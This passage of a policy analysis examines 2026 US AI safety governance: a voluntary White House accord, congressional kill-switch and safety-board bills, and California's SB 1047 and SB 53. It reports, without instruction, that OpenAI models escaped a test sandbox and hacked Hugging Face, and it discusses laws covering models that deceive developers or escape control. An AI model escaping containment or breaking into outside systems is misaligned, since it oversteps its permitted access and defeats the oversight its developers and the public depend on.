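4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the teams and auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The accord resembles the system that American public companies use for their accounts, which has internal controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor and an audit committee of the board, but no law backs the accord. In accounting, the law requires the outside audit and makes the auditor's opinion public, and since 2002 a separate body has inspected the auditors.

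Its wording is also softer than some coverage implied. Free Press Journal wrote that the document "mandates" the four layers, but Mascellino reports that companies "should" establish them and that the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements. The clause on later turning the measures into law sets no date and does not specify what would make a law necessary.

### The accord against the four parts of a binding act

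Of the four parts, the accord comes closest to having a duty. Its list is shorter than the 2023 one and deals more with how a company organises itself, so some of it is easier to verify, such as whether the company has a board committee for this purpose. But "robust" controls could mean almost anything, and the first layer does not specify a test result that should stop a release. If an auditor finds that a company's monitoring misses one in five attempted break-ins, the company should fix the problem, but the accord sets no deadline and does not specify whether the company can keep selling the model in the meantime.

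The 2026 pledge calls for an outside auditor to assess a company's controls. This improves on 2023, when outsiders tested models but nobody had to assess those controls. The audit's value depends on who chooses the auditor and who reads the findings. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that companies can apparently pick their own evaluators and need not publish the results. A company that dislikes one auditor's methods could hire another.

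The accord has no outside enforcer or penalty. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. When Trump listed agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the Federal Trade Commission. The commission can sue companies that deceive consumers, including by breaking public promises, and such a suit is probably the most plausible way for a voluntary pledge to acquire legal force.

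For the deterrence condition, Trump's phrase "morally binding" means that the expected fine is zero and a company that breaks its word loses only reputation. That may be enough to make companies hire an auditor and set up a committee, since both cost very little at their size and failing to do so would be embarrassing. Complying would cost far more if an auditor found a serious fault just before a launch worth billions of dollars. The accord would then rely on directors to act on a report that nobody outside may ever see.

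### Defenders and doubters

Defenders of the accord gave different accounts of what it was for. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, took this to mean that Sacks considered the job done. According to Basu, Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". Zuckerberg used almost the same words at a press briefing, according to Duball, and added that it was not "the only thing we will ever do".

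Trump's argument was partly about expertise. "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models," he said, because they are so complex. Leung makes a similar case for letting companies lead. The models' complexity is a reason for the government to hire people who understand them, or to rely on outside specialists, as the accord does in its third layer. It is a weaker reason for having no penalty, since a regulator does not need to understand a model to fine a company for failing to hire an auditor.

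The accord is more defensible as a way to coordinate, since a company loses less by hiring a strict auditor if its rivals do the same. But without published findings, each of the six companies has little reason to believe that the others will keep their promise. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, was more sceptical and argued that only liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the dangers.

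Sacks's and Amodei's readings lead to different predictions about Congress. If the accord was a start, its supporters should have begun working on a law. But its safety measures remained voluntary, and Trump continued to oppose federal legislation, Duball reports. The House Speaker, Mike Johnson, said that rapid technological change had made an earlier set of proposals obsolete and that agreement was "elusive". On the day of the signing, the Senate blocked AI bills. According to Basu, Trump did ask Congress for one AI law that day, to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", after ordering federal agencies to make the same change.

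### Steps taken since the signing

The accord has had more follow-up than the 2023 commitments. In early October the White House set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its job includes carrying out the accord, and Clayton may allow the industry to create its own standards body, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter in mid-October. The task force also told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

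On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists five promises and now names SpaceX in place of xAI. The promises differ in how much an outsider could verify.

| Deadline | Promise | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The company's word, if it gives it |
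| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name, if either side discloses it |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The roadmap itself |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Nothing, unless the company publishes them |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check compliance | Nothing, unless the company announces the meeting |

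Because the pledge has dates, journalists can ask all six companies in January who their auditor is and report which ones refuse to answer. This makes reputation a slightly stronger constraint. But only the roadmap is inherently public, and the last promise is just to "aim" for a meeting. Stan notes that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The first deadline is the end of December, so it is too early to know whether any audit will change a model or a release.

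A government can also do more than set dates to support self-regulation. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026), by Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, argues that self-regulation can work for AI if the government and others take part. Short and Toffel's results suggest that the most useful contribution would be regular inspection of all six companies. The task force could, for example, require a copy of each audit and repeat a sample of the auditor's tests. Even if the results stayed secret, companies would know that an outsider could discover a careless audit, though the public would still have to trust the task force.

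### Coercion in June 2026

Three months before the accord, the same administration had shown that it could force a company to act. In June 2026 Trump issued an executive order that disclaimed any licensing requirement and called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that these events amount to licensing in practice.

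This was much closer to binding action than either pledge. The Commerce Department enforces export-control law, and wilful violators can face heavy fines and prison. Anthropic complied and lost 19 days of sales of its best products. The episode also suggests that the government had the power to do more than settle for a voluntary accord in September.

It was a poor example of public accountability, however, because the public could see so little of it. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Outsiders could see that the models became unavailable and later returned. Unless the government publishes its concerns and what resolved them, outsiders cannot judge whether the returned models were any safer, or whether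 the government would treat another company's model the same way.

Such a decision is also hard to contest. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department's main export-control statute, exempts most actions under it from the usual federal requirements to consult the public before making a rule. It also exempts them from ordinary court review, in which a judge can strike down a decision as arbitrary. A company can still bring a constitutional claim or negotiate in private, but a member of the public who thinks the government withdrew a safe model or restored a dangerous one has almost no way to challenge the decision.

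Secrecy also allows doubts about the government's motive. Basu describes Amodei as a "bogeyman" to Trump's political movement, and Anthropic was the company that had to withdraw its models. That doesn't show that politics influenced the decision, since Anthropic's models may have been the most dangerous available. But without a published standard, neither the government nor its critics can settle the question.

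The June action may have made the companies more willing to sign in September and more careful to keep their pledges, since they now know the government can remove a product from the market within days. Companies can respond sensibly to this threat only if they know what triggers it. Some details must stay secret, because hackers could use a full account of how a model helps them. The Commerce Department could still have published a short notice naming the type of danger, the test that revealed it and the condition for putting the models back on sale.

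## An Anthropic researcher's resignation and the response in Congress

On 8 September 2026, three weeks before the companies signed the accord, Jacob Coxon posted on X that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade is out. Coxon had worked for three years on training large models at two of the signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic, and his warning gave Congress a strong reason to write a binding rule. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, reported that he had quit Anthropic after four months there and given up his shares in the company.

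The post drew more than 100 million views within days, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). Several people still at Anthropic backed Coxon, which made the criticism harder to dismiss as a disgruntled former employee's complaint. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon "correct" and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon on more than he disagreed.

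Outsiders learned more about insiders' beliefs than about the companies' actions. Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic of racing ahead irresponsibly, according to Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026). Racing ahead is not illegal, so regulators and prosecutors had no obvious case to open, and only legislators could turn the complaint into a legal duty for the companies.

The companies acted first. On 9 September OpenAI said it was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements. Amodei then called for the industry to slow down, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed. According to Carson (2026), in *The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow*, both had promised by the following weekend to give independent evaluators continuing access to their companies, similar to an employee's. Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation,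 called this meaningful progress but objected that it still depended on the companies' goodwill. Coxon was only one cause, as Amodei also cited an incident that summer in which OpenAI's models had hacked another company.

### Reactions in both parties

Dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for urgent action. Reuters found that the reaction was broader than it had been to earlier warnings from AI company staff, and that it included members who rarely spoke about AI. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, wrote that Congress could not ignore the issue but should make policy deliberately, because "we need AI to flourish".

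The senior Democrat on one House committee told Solender anonymously, "I think he's wrong", and said that people who made such extreme predictions usually damaged their own credibility. The member still supported a proposal for a special committee on AI, partly because its staff could learn the subject so that other members' staff wouldn't have to.

Senator John Thune, a Republican, was working on a bill well before the resignation, as he told Reuters in late July. The News International nonetheless credited the resignation with bringing him together on that bill with Ted Cruz, a fellow Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Moran and the Democrat Ted Lieu had also proposed their AI Kill Switch Act in July. Coxon's post drew attention to this existing work and may have sped some of it up.

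The House had only four working days to use that attention before a recess that would last until after the November election. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported that some House Democrats asked the Speaker, Mike Johnson, to delay the recess until members had passed AI safeguards. Johnson planned a vote that week on a narrow bill about data centres and showed no sign of wanting a broader one. Many Democrats were already describing AI as a job for 2027, when they hoped to be in the majority.

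### The bills that followed

The most promising Senate bill was the one Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune were negotiating. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce it within a week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described disputes over how far it should go. According to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026), the negotiators were considering a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft would also override state AI laws.

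Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by 29 September. Cruz said he was frustrated and that any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress.

Other members went ahead with their own bills, which differed widely in ambition.

| Proposal | Main terms | Position in September 2026 |
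|---|---|---|
| Lieu and Moran's AI Kill Switch Act | The largest developers must be able to contain or shut down their models, and the government can order a shutdown after a serious incident | Already before the House when Coxon resigned |
| Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune's draft | A duty of care, federal power to block unsafe models, and an override of state AI laws | Stalled before its introduction |
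| John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act | Advanced models sold in the United States must have a kill switch, which the company controls | Rand Paul objected on 16 September |
| Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's bill | A permanent ban on superintelligence and a new Cabinet department for AI | Unveiled on 23 September |
| Mark Warner's AI Risk Management and Security Act | A federal AI Safety Board with enforceable standards and early access to new models | Cruz objected on 29 September |

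Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, also pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their bill, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). Stanciuc reported on 15 September that senators expected none of the proposals from Kennedy, Sanders and Hawley to advance (*Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, 2026).

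### How unanimous consent works

A bill normally reaches the Senate floor only if the majority leader, then Thune, chooses to spend time on it. If opponents want to keep talking, 60 of the 100 senators must vote to end the debate.

Unanimous consent avoids all this. A senator asks the Senate to pass a bill immediately, and the bill passes without a recorded vote unless somebody objects. The Senate handles most of its routine business this way, usually after party leaders have checked privately that no one objects. A single objection stops the request, and the objector doesn't need a good reason. If each of the other 99 senators independently had a 1% chance of objecting, the request would fail about 63% of the time.

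A disputed bill therefore almost never passes this way. But the procedure lets any senator raise a subject that the leadership would rather avoid, and it obliges at least one opponent to object in public.

### Kennedy's kill switch

Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, made his request on the evening of 16 September. His bill would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to include a way to shut it down. Companies would decide when to use it, whereas Lieu and Moran's bill would also let the government order a shutdown. Kennedy worried that a model able to improve itself might escape human control, according to Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

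Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected that the requirement was too open-ended and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence instead. Kennedy refused because another study could mean more delay. According to Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026), Paul told reporters the next day that it would be "crazy" to regulate a whole industry in one day on the Senate floor.

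Paul had a point about scope, but a drafter could meet it by limiting the duty to models above a certain size or capability. A harder problem is that a switch helps only while the model runs on machines the company controls, so it would do nothing about a stolen copy. A committee could have taken evidence on both problems, but a request on the floor gave no opportunity for that.

### Warner's safety board

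Warner, a Virginia Democrat, made his request on 29 September, the day of the accord. His bill would create an AI Safety Board inside the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes the bill's main requirements for frontier developers. Developers would have to adopt safety plans and give the board access to a new model at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours for incidents that posed an imminent threat to national security.

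This is much closer to binding action than the accord because it gives developers duties with deadlines and lets an outside body check some of them. The 45 days is also longer than the voluntary maximum of 30 days that Trump requested in his June order. The standards' power to deter a company would depend on the penalties for violating them and on whether the board had enough staff to examine a model in 45 days.

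Warner told the Senate that the bill was "as pared down as possible" and that he had not met a member of either party who thought Congress should do nothing. Brian Schatz, a Democratic co-sponsor from Hawaii, argued that companies about to go public in record share sales could not be trusted to put safety before profit.

Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, objected that the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and said he preferred a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to deal with what he called a patchwork of state laws. He warned against legislating hastily or behind closed doors during a technological race with China.

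The complaint about the Commerce Department is a little odd, because the draft Cruz was negotiating might have given the commerce secretary considerable power too. His real disagreement with Warner may have been over who could review the department's decisions and what would happen to state laws. Senators can negotiate both issues, but not in the few minutes a unanimous consent request takes.

### Position-taking or the only way to the floor

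Both requests can be read as position-taking. Kennedy told Fox News that there was "no appetite" among Senate Republicans to do anything, so he must have expected to lose. Warner's bill was so new that it had no number. The House had already left when Warner asked the Senate to pass it, so even a unanimous Senate could not have made it law before the election. Warner was up for re-election five weeks later, and the research on grandstanding gives some reason to think a well-publicised speech would not have hurt him.

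Alternatively, neither senator may have had a better way to get the bill considered. Warner was in the minority party, and Cruz, who chaired the committee most likely to handle Warner's bill, was working on a rival one. Kennedy was in the majority, but its leaders weren't interested. Hawley and Blumenthal had asked the leaders for a vote and had not got one by the time the Senate left. A senator can also try to attach a proposal to a bill that Congress has to pass, such as the annual defence bill, but that too usually needs party leaders' cooperation.

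Electoral motives also explain Kennedy's request less well than Warner's, since Kennedy does not face voters again until 2028. The requests did produce some information. Before 29 September, Cruz could support AI safety in general terms while his talks with Klobuchar dragged on. Afterwards, anyone who wanted his vote knew he would ask for outside judges and limits on state laws.

The two readings are compatible, because a senator can sincerely want a bill and also enjoy being seen to ask for it. Whatever the motive, the requests left frontier developers with no new duty. The senators' next actions are better evidence of how much they care. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, reported that Warner said on 1 October that he would keep pushing the bill. Belmore also noted that two of Warner's other bills, on cybersecurity in health care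 and customer service at the tax agency, had passed the Senate, so he evidently knew how to get a bill through when few people opposed it.

### The case against legislating in alarm

On 5 October Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator from Ohio, wrote to Amodei to complain about his "alarmist approach". *‘Panic-inducing’* (Stan, 2026) gives the letter's main arguments. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors valued it at close to $2 trillion, about 42 times its revenue. Moreno could not understand how the company could invite Americans to invest their savings while warning them that its product might lead to their extinction. He also objected that Amodei's warnings did not explain how AI could defend people against the same threats.

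If Amodei thinks there is a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", as Moreno quotes him, it is fair to ask why Anthropic continues and what its leaders really believe. But the apparent contradiction does not show that the warning is false. Companies selling shares have a legal duty not to mislead investors about serious risks, so keeping quiet to reassure them could be unlawful. Coxon also gave up his shares, so the suspicion that talk of danger is a sales technique fits him badly.

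A stronger argument for waiting is that Hubinger's forecast of more than 10% is a personal judgement, with no accepted method for checking it. A legislature that acts on such a number may choose a remedy because it is dramatic, as a kill switch arguably is, and then find the law hard to repeal. Paul and Moran both made versions of this point without dismissing the danger.

This argument is stronger against some bills than others. A permanent ban on superintelligence makes sense only if the forecasts are roughly right, but a duty to report incidents is useful even if extinction is very unlikely, because AI models have already broken into outside systems. Carson bases his case for mandatory reporting mostly on those incidents, which he says are "not a reason to panic". He would also require companies to keep the records of what their models did. If Coxon is wrong, such a law will have meant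 some paperwork for developers and perhaps a few weeks' delay.

### A hearing in New York City

The day Moreno sent his letter, the New York City Council held a hearing on AI at which Coxon was due to testify at the invitation of the Council's Speaker, Julie Menin. According to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026), the other expected witnesses included Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who helped write the 2024 open letter on a right to warn.

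The Council also wanted the companies to answer in public. Meta agreed early. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed after Menin's office warned that it could subpoena them, and the Council subpoenaed SpaceX's AI unit after the unit failed to reply. The city had made itself what Bovens calls a forum, to which some of the largest technology companies had to explain themselves. The companies mostly sent policy staff, but Anthropic sent Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities.

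The Council had several bills to discuss. One would give whistleblowers a share of any penalty the authorities recovered from an AI company after a report. Others would let people harmed by AI sue developers in some circumstances and require outside validation of certain systems before anyone used them in the city.

The whistleblower bill would help only where a penalty already exists, so Coxon would have earned nothing for reporting that two companies were moving too fast. The validation bill would create its own duty, but a developer could keep a product out of New York and release it everywhere else. A federal law that overrode state rules, as Cruz wanted, would probably override the city's rules too.

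### AI in the 2026 midterms

Attention to AI lasted until the election on 3 November, but it shifted to other concerns. WilmerHale, a law firm, found in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) that AI had become a prominent issue and that candidates of both parties campaigned on it. They talked about job losses, electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. These concerns are closer to daily life than the loss of control that Coxon warned about, and a candidate could win on any of them without promising that frontier models would be tested.

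Campaign groups had been preparing for more than a year. Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments to support candidates friendly to the industry. Its funders included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, which Carson helps to lead and which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Each side therefore had money from a frontier developer or a senior executive at one, so the contest did not simply set the industry against its critics.

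Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. Transformer, an AI policy publication, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and the pro-safety groups well, and that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

These judgements are consistent if both groups' results mostly reflected the national swing. In a landslide, a group that happened to back more of the winning side looks successful, whatever it spent its money on. Voters also had other reasons to punish Republicans. An Associated Press-NORC poll at the start of October found that only 17% of adults approved of Trump's handling of the cost of living, and Navigator Research had found that inflation ranked well above AI among voters' concerns. Alex Bores, who had centred his campaign on AI regulation, had lost his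 primary in June.

Supporting regulation does not appear to have lost candidates votes, and industry money did not reliably defeat those who supported it. That could matter, because a legislator who feared the industry's campaign groups in September has less reason to fear them now. But it would be wrong to conclude that voters removed the Republican majority because it had blocked AI bills.

### What the election can change in law

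Neither Warner's bill nor Kennedy's had become law by early December 2026. Both bills will expire with the current Congress on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

Democrats will then control the committees and the calendar in both houses. Cruz will lose the power to decide what the Commerce Committee considers, though he can still object to unanimous consent requests. Committees can also subpoena companies, and WilmerHale expects AI to be at the top of the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. A subpoena for test records could reveal things that Coxon's post did not, though a hearing could just as well produce more speeches.

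Some companies were adjusting to the likely result before the vote. *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) reported on 2 October that industry leaders were preparing for a Democratic Congress despite their warm welcome at the White House. Leung thought this kind of expectation would make companies act early.

Transformer concluded that strong AI legislation had become much more likely but would still need Trump's signature. Without it, supporters would need two-thirds of those voting in each house to override a veto. They would also usually need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate. The election changed who can bring a bill to a vote but did not remove either requirement.

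The two readings of September will be easier to tell apart once Democrats control the calendar in January. Those who said they had no route to a vote will then have one, and they can hold hearings on a bill's details, amend it and record who opposes it. Passing a strict bill will still not settle which reading is right if everyone knows that Trump will veto it, because members could then please voters without expecting it to become law. A bill that Trump might sign would be a harder test, because Republicans would probably demand that it override state AI laws, and Democrats would have to decide whether a new federal duty was worth losing those laws.

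## Frontier AI laws in California, New York and the European Union

Congress has imposed almost no legal duties on frontier developers, but other legislatures have imposed some. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, California passed a law for frontier developers in 2025, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. Each law includes a duty, some way to check compliance, an enforcer and a penalty. The laws differ greatly in how much a company would lose by breaking them.

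### California's vetoed bill, SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. A developer would have had to write a safety plan before training, keep the ability to shut the model down, and take reasonable care to prevent it from causing mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage. The developer could not have released a model that still posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

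An early version of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* (2024) also created a state Frontier Model Division to receive incident reports. It required operators of large computing clusters to vet customers who bought enough computing power to train such a model. Bustamante, summarising the bill for a European legal database, records that Wiener removed the division and a penalty for perjury in August, after advice from the industry. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reports that a nine-member Board of Frontier Models replaced the division, and that the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio backed the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for several of the August changes, then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The bill passed the Assembly 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9.

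Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. The first argument resembles Edelman's complaint about regulation, but Newsom used it against a bill with annual audits and large penalties.

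A year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, which also covers only the largest models and also ignores the setting in which they are used, so neither of his objections on those points can have been decisive for long. The two bills differed most in how much they required of companies. CalChamber, the state's main business lobby, had welcomed the veto, saying SB 1047 would have "stifled AI innovation" (CalChamber 2024).

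### What SB 53 kept and what it lost

On the day of the veto, Newsom said that leading AI experts would help the state find another approach, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Their working group reported in June 2025. The next month, in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, Senator Scott Wiener announced that he was rebuilding another bill, SB 53, around the group's advice to "trust, but verify". Newsom signed SB 53 that September.

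| | SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | SB 53, as signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of catastrophe is unreasonable | The company publishes its own way of deciding |
| Ability to shut a model down | Compulsory | Not compulsory |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| New supervisory body | Board of Frontier Models | None; an existing emergency office receives reports |
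| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Checks on cloud customers | Compulsory | None |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost for a first violation that causes harm or an imminent threat, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

The threshold of 10^26 operations remained, as did the written safety plan, incident reports, whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster.

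SB 53 was weakened in its last month in the legislature. An analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists the concessions Wiener made "to address opposition concerns". The amendments removed the requirement for an independent audit from 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for the full set of duties from $100 million to $500 million. Companies would have to report some kinds of incident only if they caused actual harm. Companies also no longer had to publish risk assessments of models they used internally, and could send the state confidential summaries instead.

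Anthropic and a coalition of labour, civil society and AI safety groups supported the bill. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, while the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations opposed it unless Wiener amended it. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

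*The Safe Harbor Trap*, a critical essay by nomadsvagabonds, describes an August 2025 letter in which OpenAI asked Governor Newsom to treat compliance with federal and international frameworks as compliance with California's rules. The final law does this only for incident reporting, and only where the state has decided that a federal standard is at least as strict.

### How SB 53 works

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps make a weapon of mass destruction, commits serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human supervision, or escapes control.

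1. A company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning, is a frontier developer. If it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, it is a "large" one and has all the duties below.
2. It publishes a safety framework covering ten subjects. They include how it recognises a dangerous capability, what it does then, how it protects model weights and how it uses outside assessors.
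3. It complies with that framework and makes no materially false statement about doing so. The law excuses a false statement made in good faith if it was reasonable at the time.
4. With each new model, it publishes a summary of its risk assessments and of how far outsiders took part. It also sends the state regular confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally.
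5. It reports a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.
6. If it fails in any of these duties, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Nobody else can seek that penalty.

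The fifth step failed its first major test in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into another company, Hugging Face. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that OpenAI had no duty to report this under California's law, because loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone or causes catastrophic harm.

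KQED adds that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but this may read the exclusion too broadly. The exclusion covers a model that deceives its developer in a test designed to provoke deception, whereas OpenAI was measuring hacking ability. Still, deception outside such a test is reportable only if it shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", which gives a company plenty of room to decide that it has nothing to report. The September 2025 amendments had narrowed these definitions less than a year earlier. Wiener told KQED that he still considered the law strong and that the work was not finished.

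### A company's own promise as a legal duty

SB 53's most unusual requirement is that a company follow a framework it writes itself. Suppose a company promises in its framework to test whether each model can help a novice break into hospital computers, and not to release one that can. Skipping the test would have drawn criticism under the 2023 White House commitments, but under SB 53 the attorney general can sue for a penalty by showing that the company skipped it, without proving that the model hurt anyone.

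In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that the company had rated as a high cybersecurity risk. The group argued that OpenAI's framework called for additional safeguards at that level. OpenAI said it had complied, because the safeguards applied only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods. Under SB 53 a judge could decide what the framework required, whereas before the law the dispute would have been a matter of public relations. The attorney general is not known to have brought a case.

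The same mechanism gives companies a reason to promise less. Vague promises are harder to enforce than precise ones, so a company's lawyers may prefer "appropriate testing" to a named test with a pass mark. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, SB 53 sets no particular standard for what companies disclose. A company may also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It could apparently weaken a promise and release a model weeks before explaining the change.

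According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety, found in 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain dangers. SB 53 makes such changes visible but doesn't prevent them.

### The penalty against the cost of delay

The deterrence condition from the first section gives a rough idea of how much SB 53's penalty matters. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company has $30 billion in annual revenue and spent $1 billion on computing to train a model. The company promised in its framework to run a test that would take three more weeks, and the delay would cost it $50 million. If it skips the test, the state has a 50% chance of finding out and, if it does, a 60% chance of winning the maximum penalty.

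The expected penalty under SB 53 is 0.5 × 0.6 × $1 million, or $300,000. Even if detection and punishment were certain, the company would pay $1 million to save $50 million. The table applies the same odds to other laws and drafts.

| Law or draft | Maximum for a first violation | Expected penalty | Larger than the $50 million cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | $0.3 million | No |
| SB 53 before the September 2025 amendments | $10 million | $3 million | No |
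| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | $1 million | $0.3 million | No |
| SB 1047 | $100 million | $30 million | No |
| EU AI Act | $900 million | $270 million | Yes |

Neither the original $10 million cap nor the reduced $1 million cap would change this company's decision. At these odds, the cap would have to exceed about $167 million. SB 1047 comes closer, but its large penalty applied only after harm or an imminent threat, so skipping a test might not have triggered it. The European maximum is 3% of worldwide annual revenue. Even with only a 6% chance of paying that maximum, the expected fine would exceed the cost of delay. But regulators seldom impose the maximum, and nobody knows whether the odds of a fine would be similar in the EU and California.

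### What the sum leaves out

One breach may involve several violations. A company that skips a test might also publish a misleading summary and make a false statement about its framework, and SB 53 doesn't specify how a court should count these. The number of violations can affect the total penalty more than the maximum for each one. California's Unfair Competition Law caps penalties at $2,500 per violation, but Johnson & Johnson ended up owing the state about $302 million for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants because the courts counted each of many thousands of communications as a violation.

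An injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, may worry a developer more than a fine. If a judge bars a company from running a type of test until it has better monitoring, the company could lose weeks of work on its next model. SB 53's penalty clause does not mention injunctions, but the Unfair Competition Law allows them and covers business practices that break other laws, so a prosecutor could use that law to enforce SB 53.

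A finding that a company broke its own safety framework could also lead to shareholder lawsuits worth far more than $1 million. Business customers may require suppliers to obey the law, so even a small penalty can put contracts at risk. In the example, all these effects together would have to cost the company about $49.7 million. A loss that large is plausible if a famous developer is caught in a clear breach, but much less plausible if the dispute is about an ambiguous sentence.

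### New York's RAISE Act

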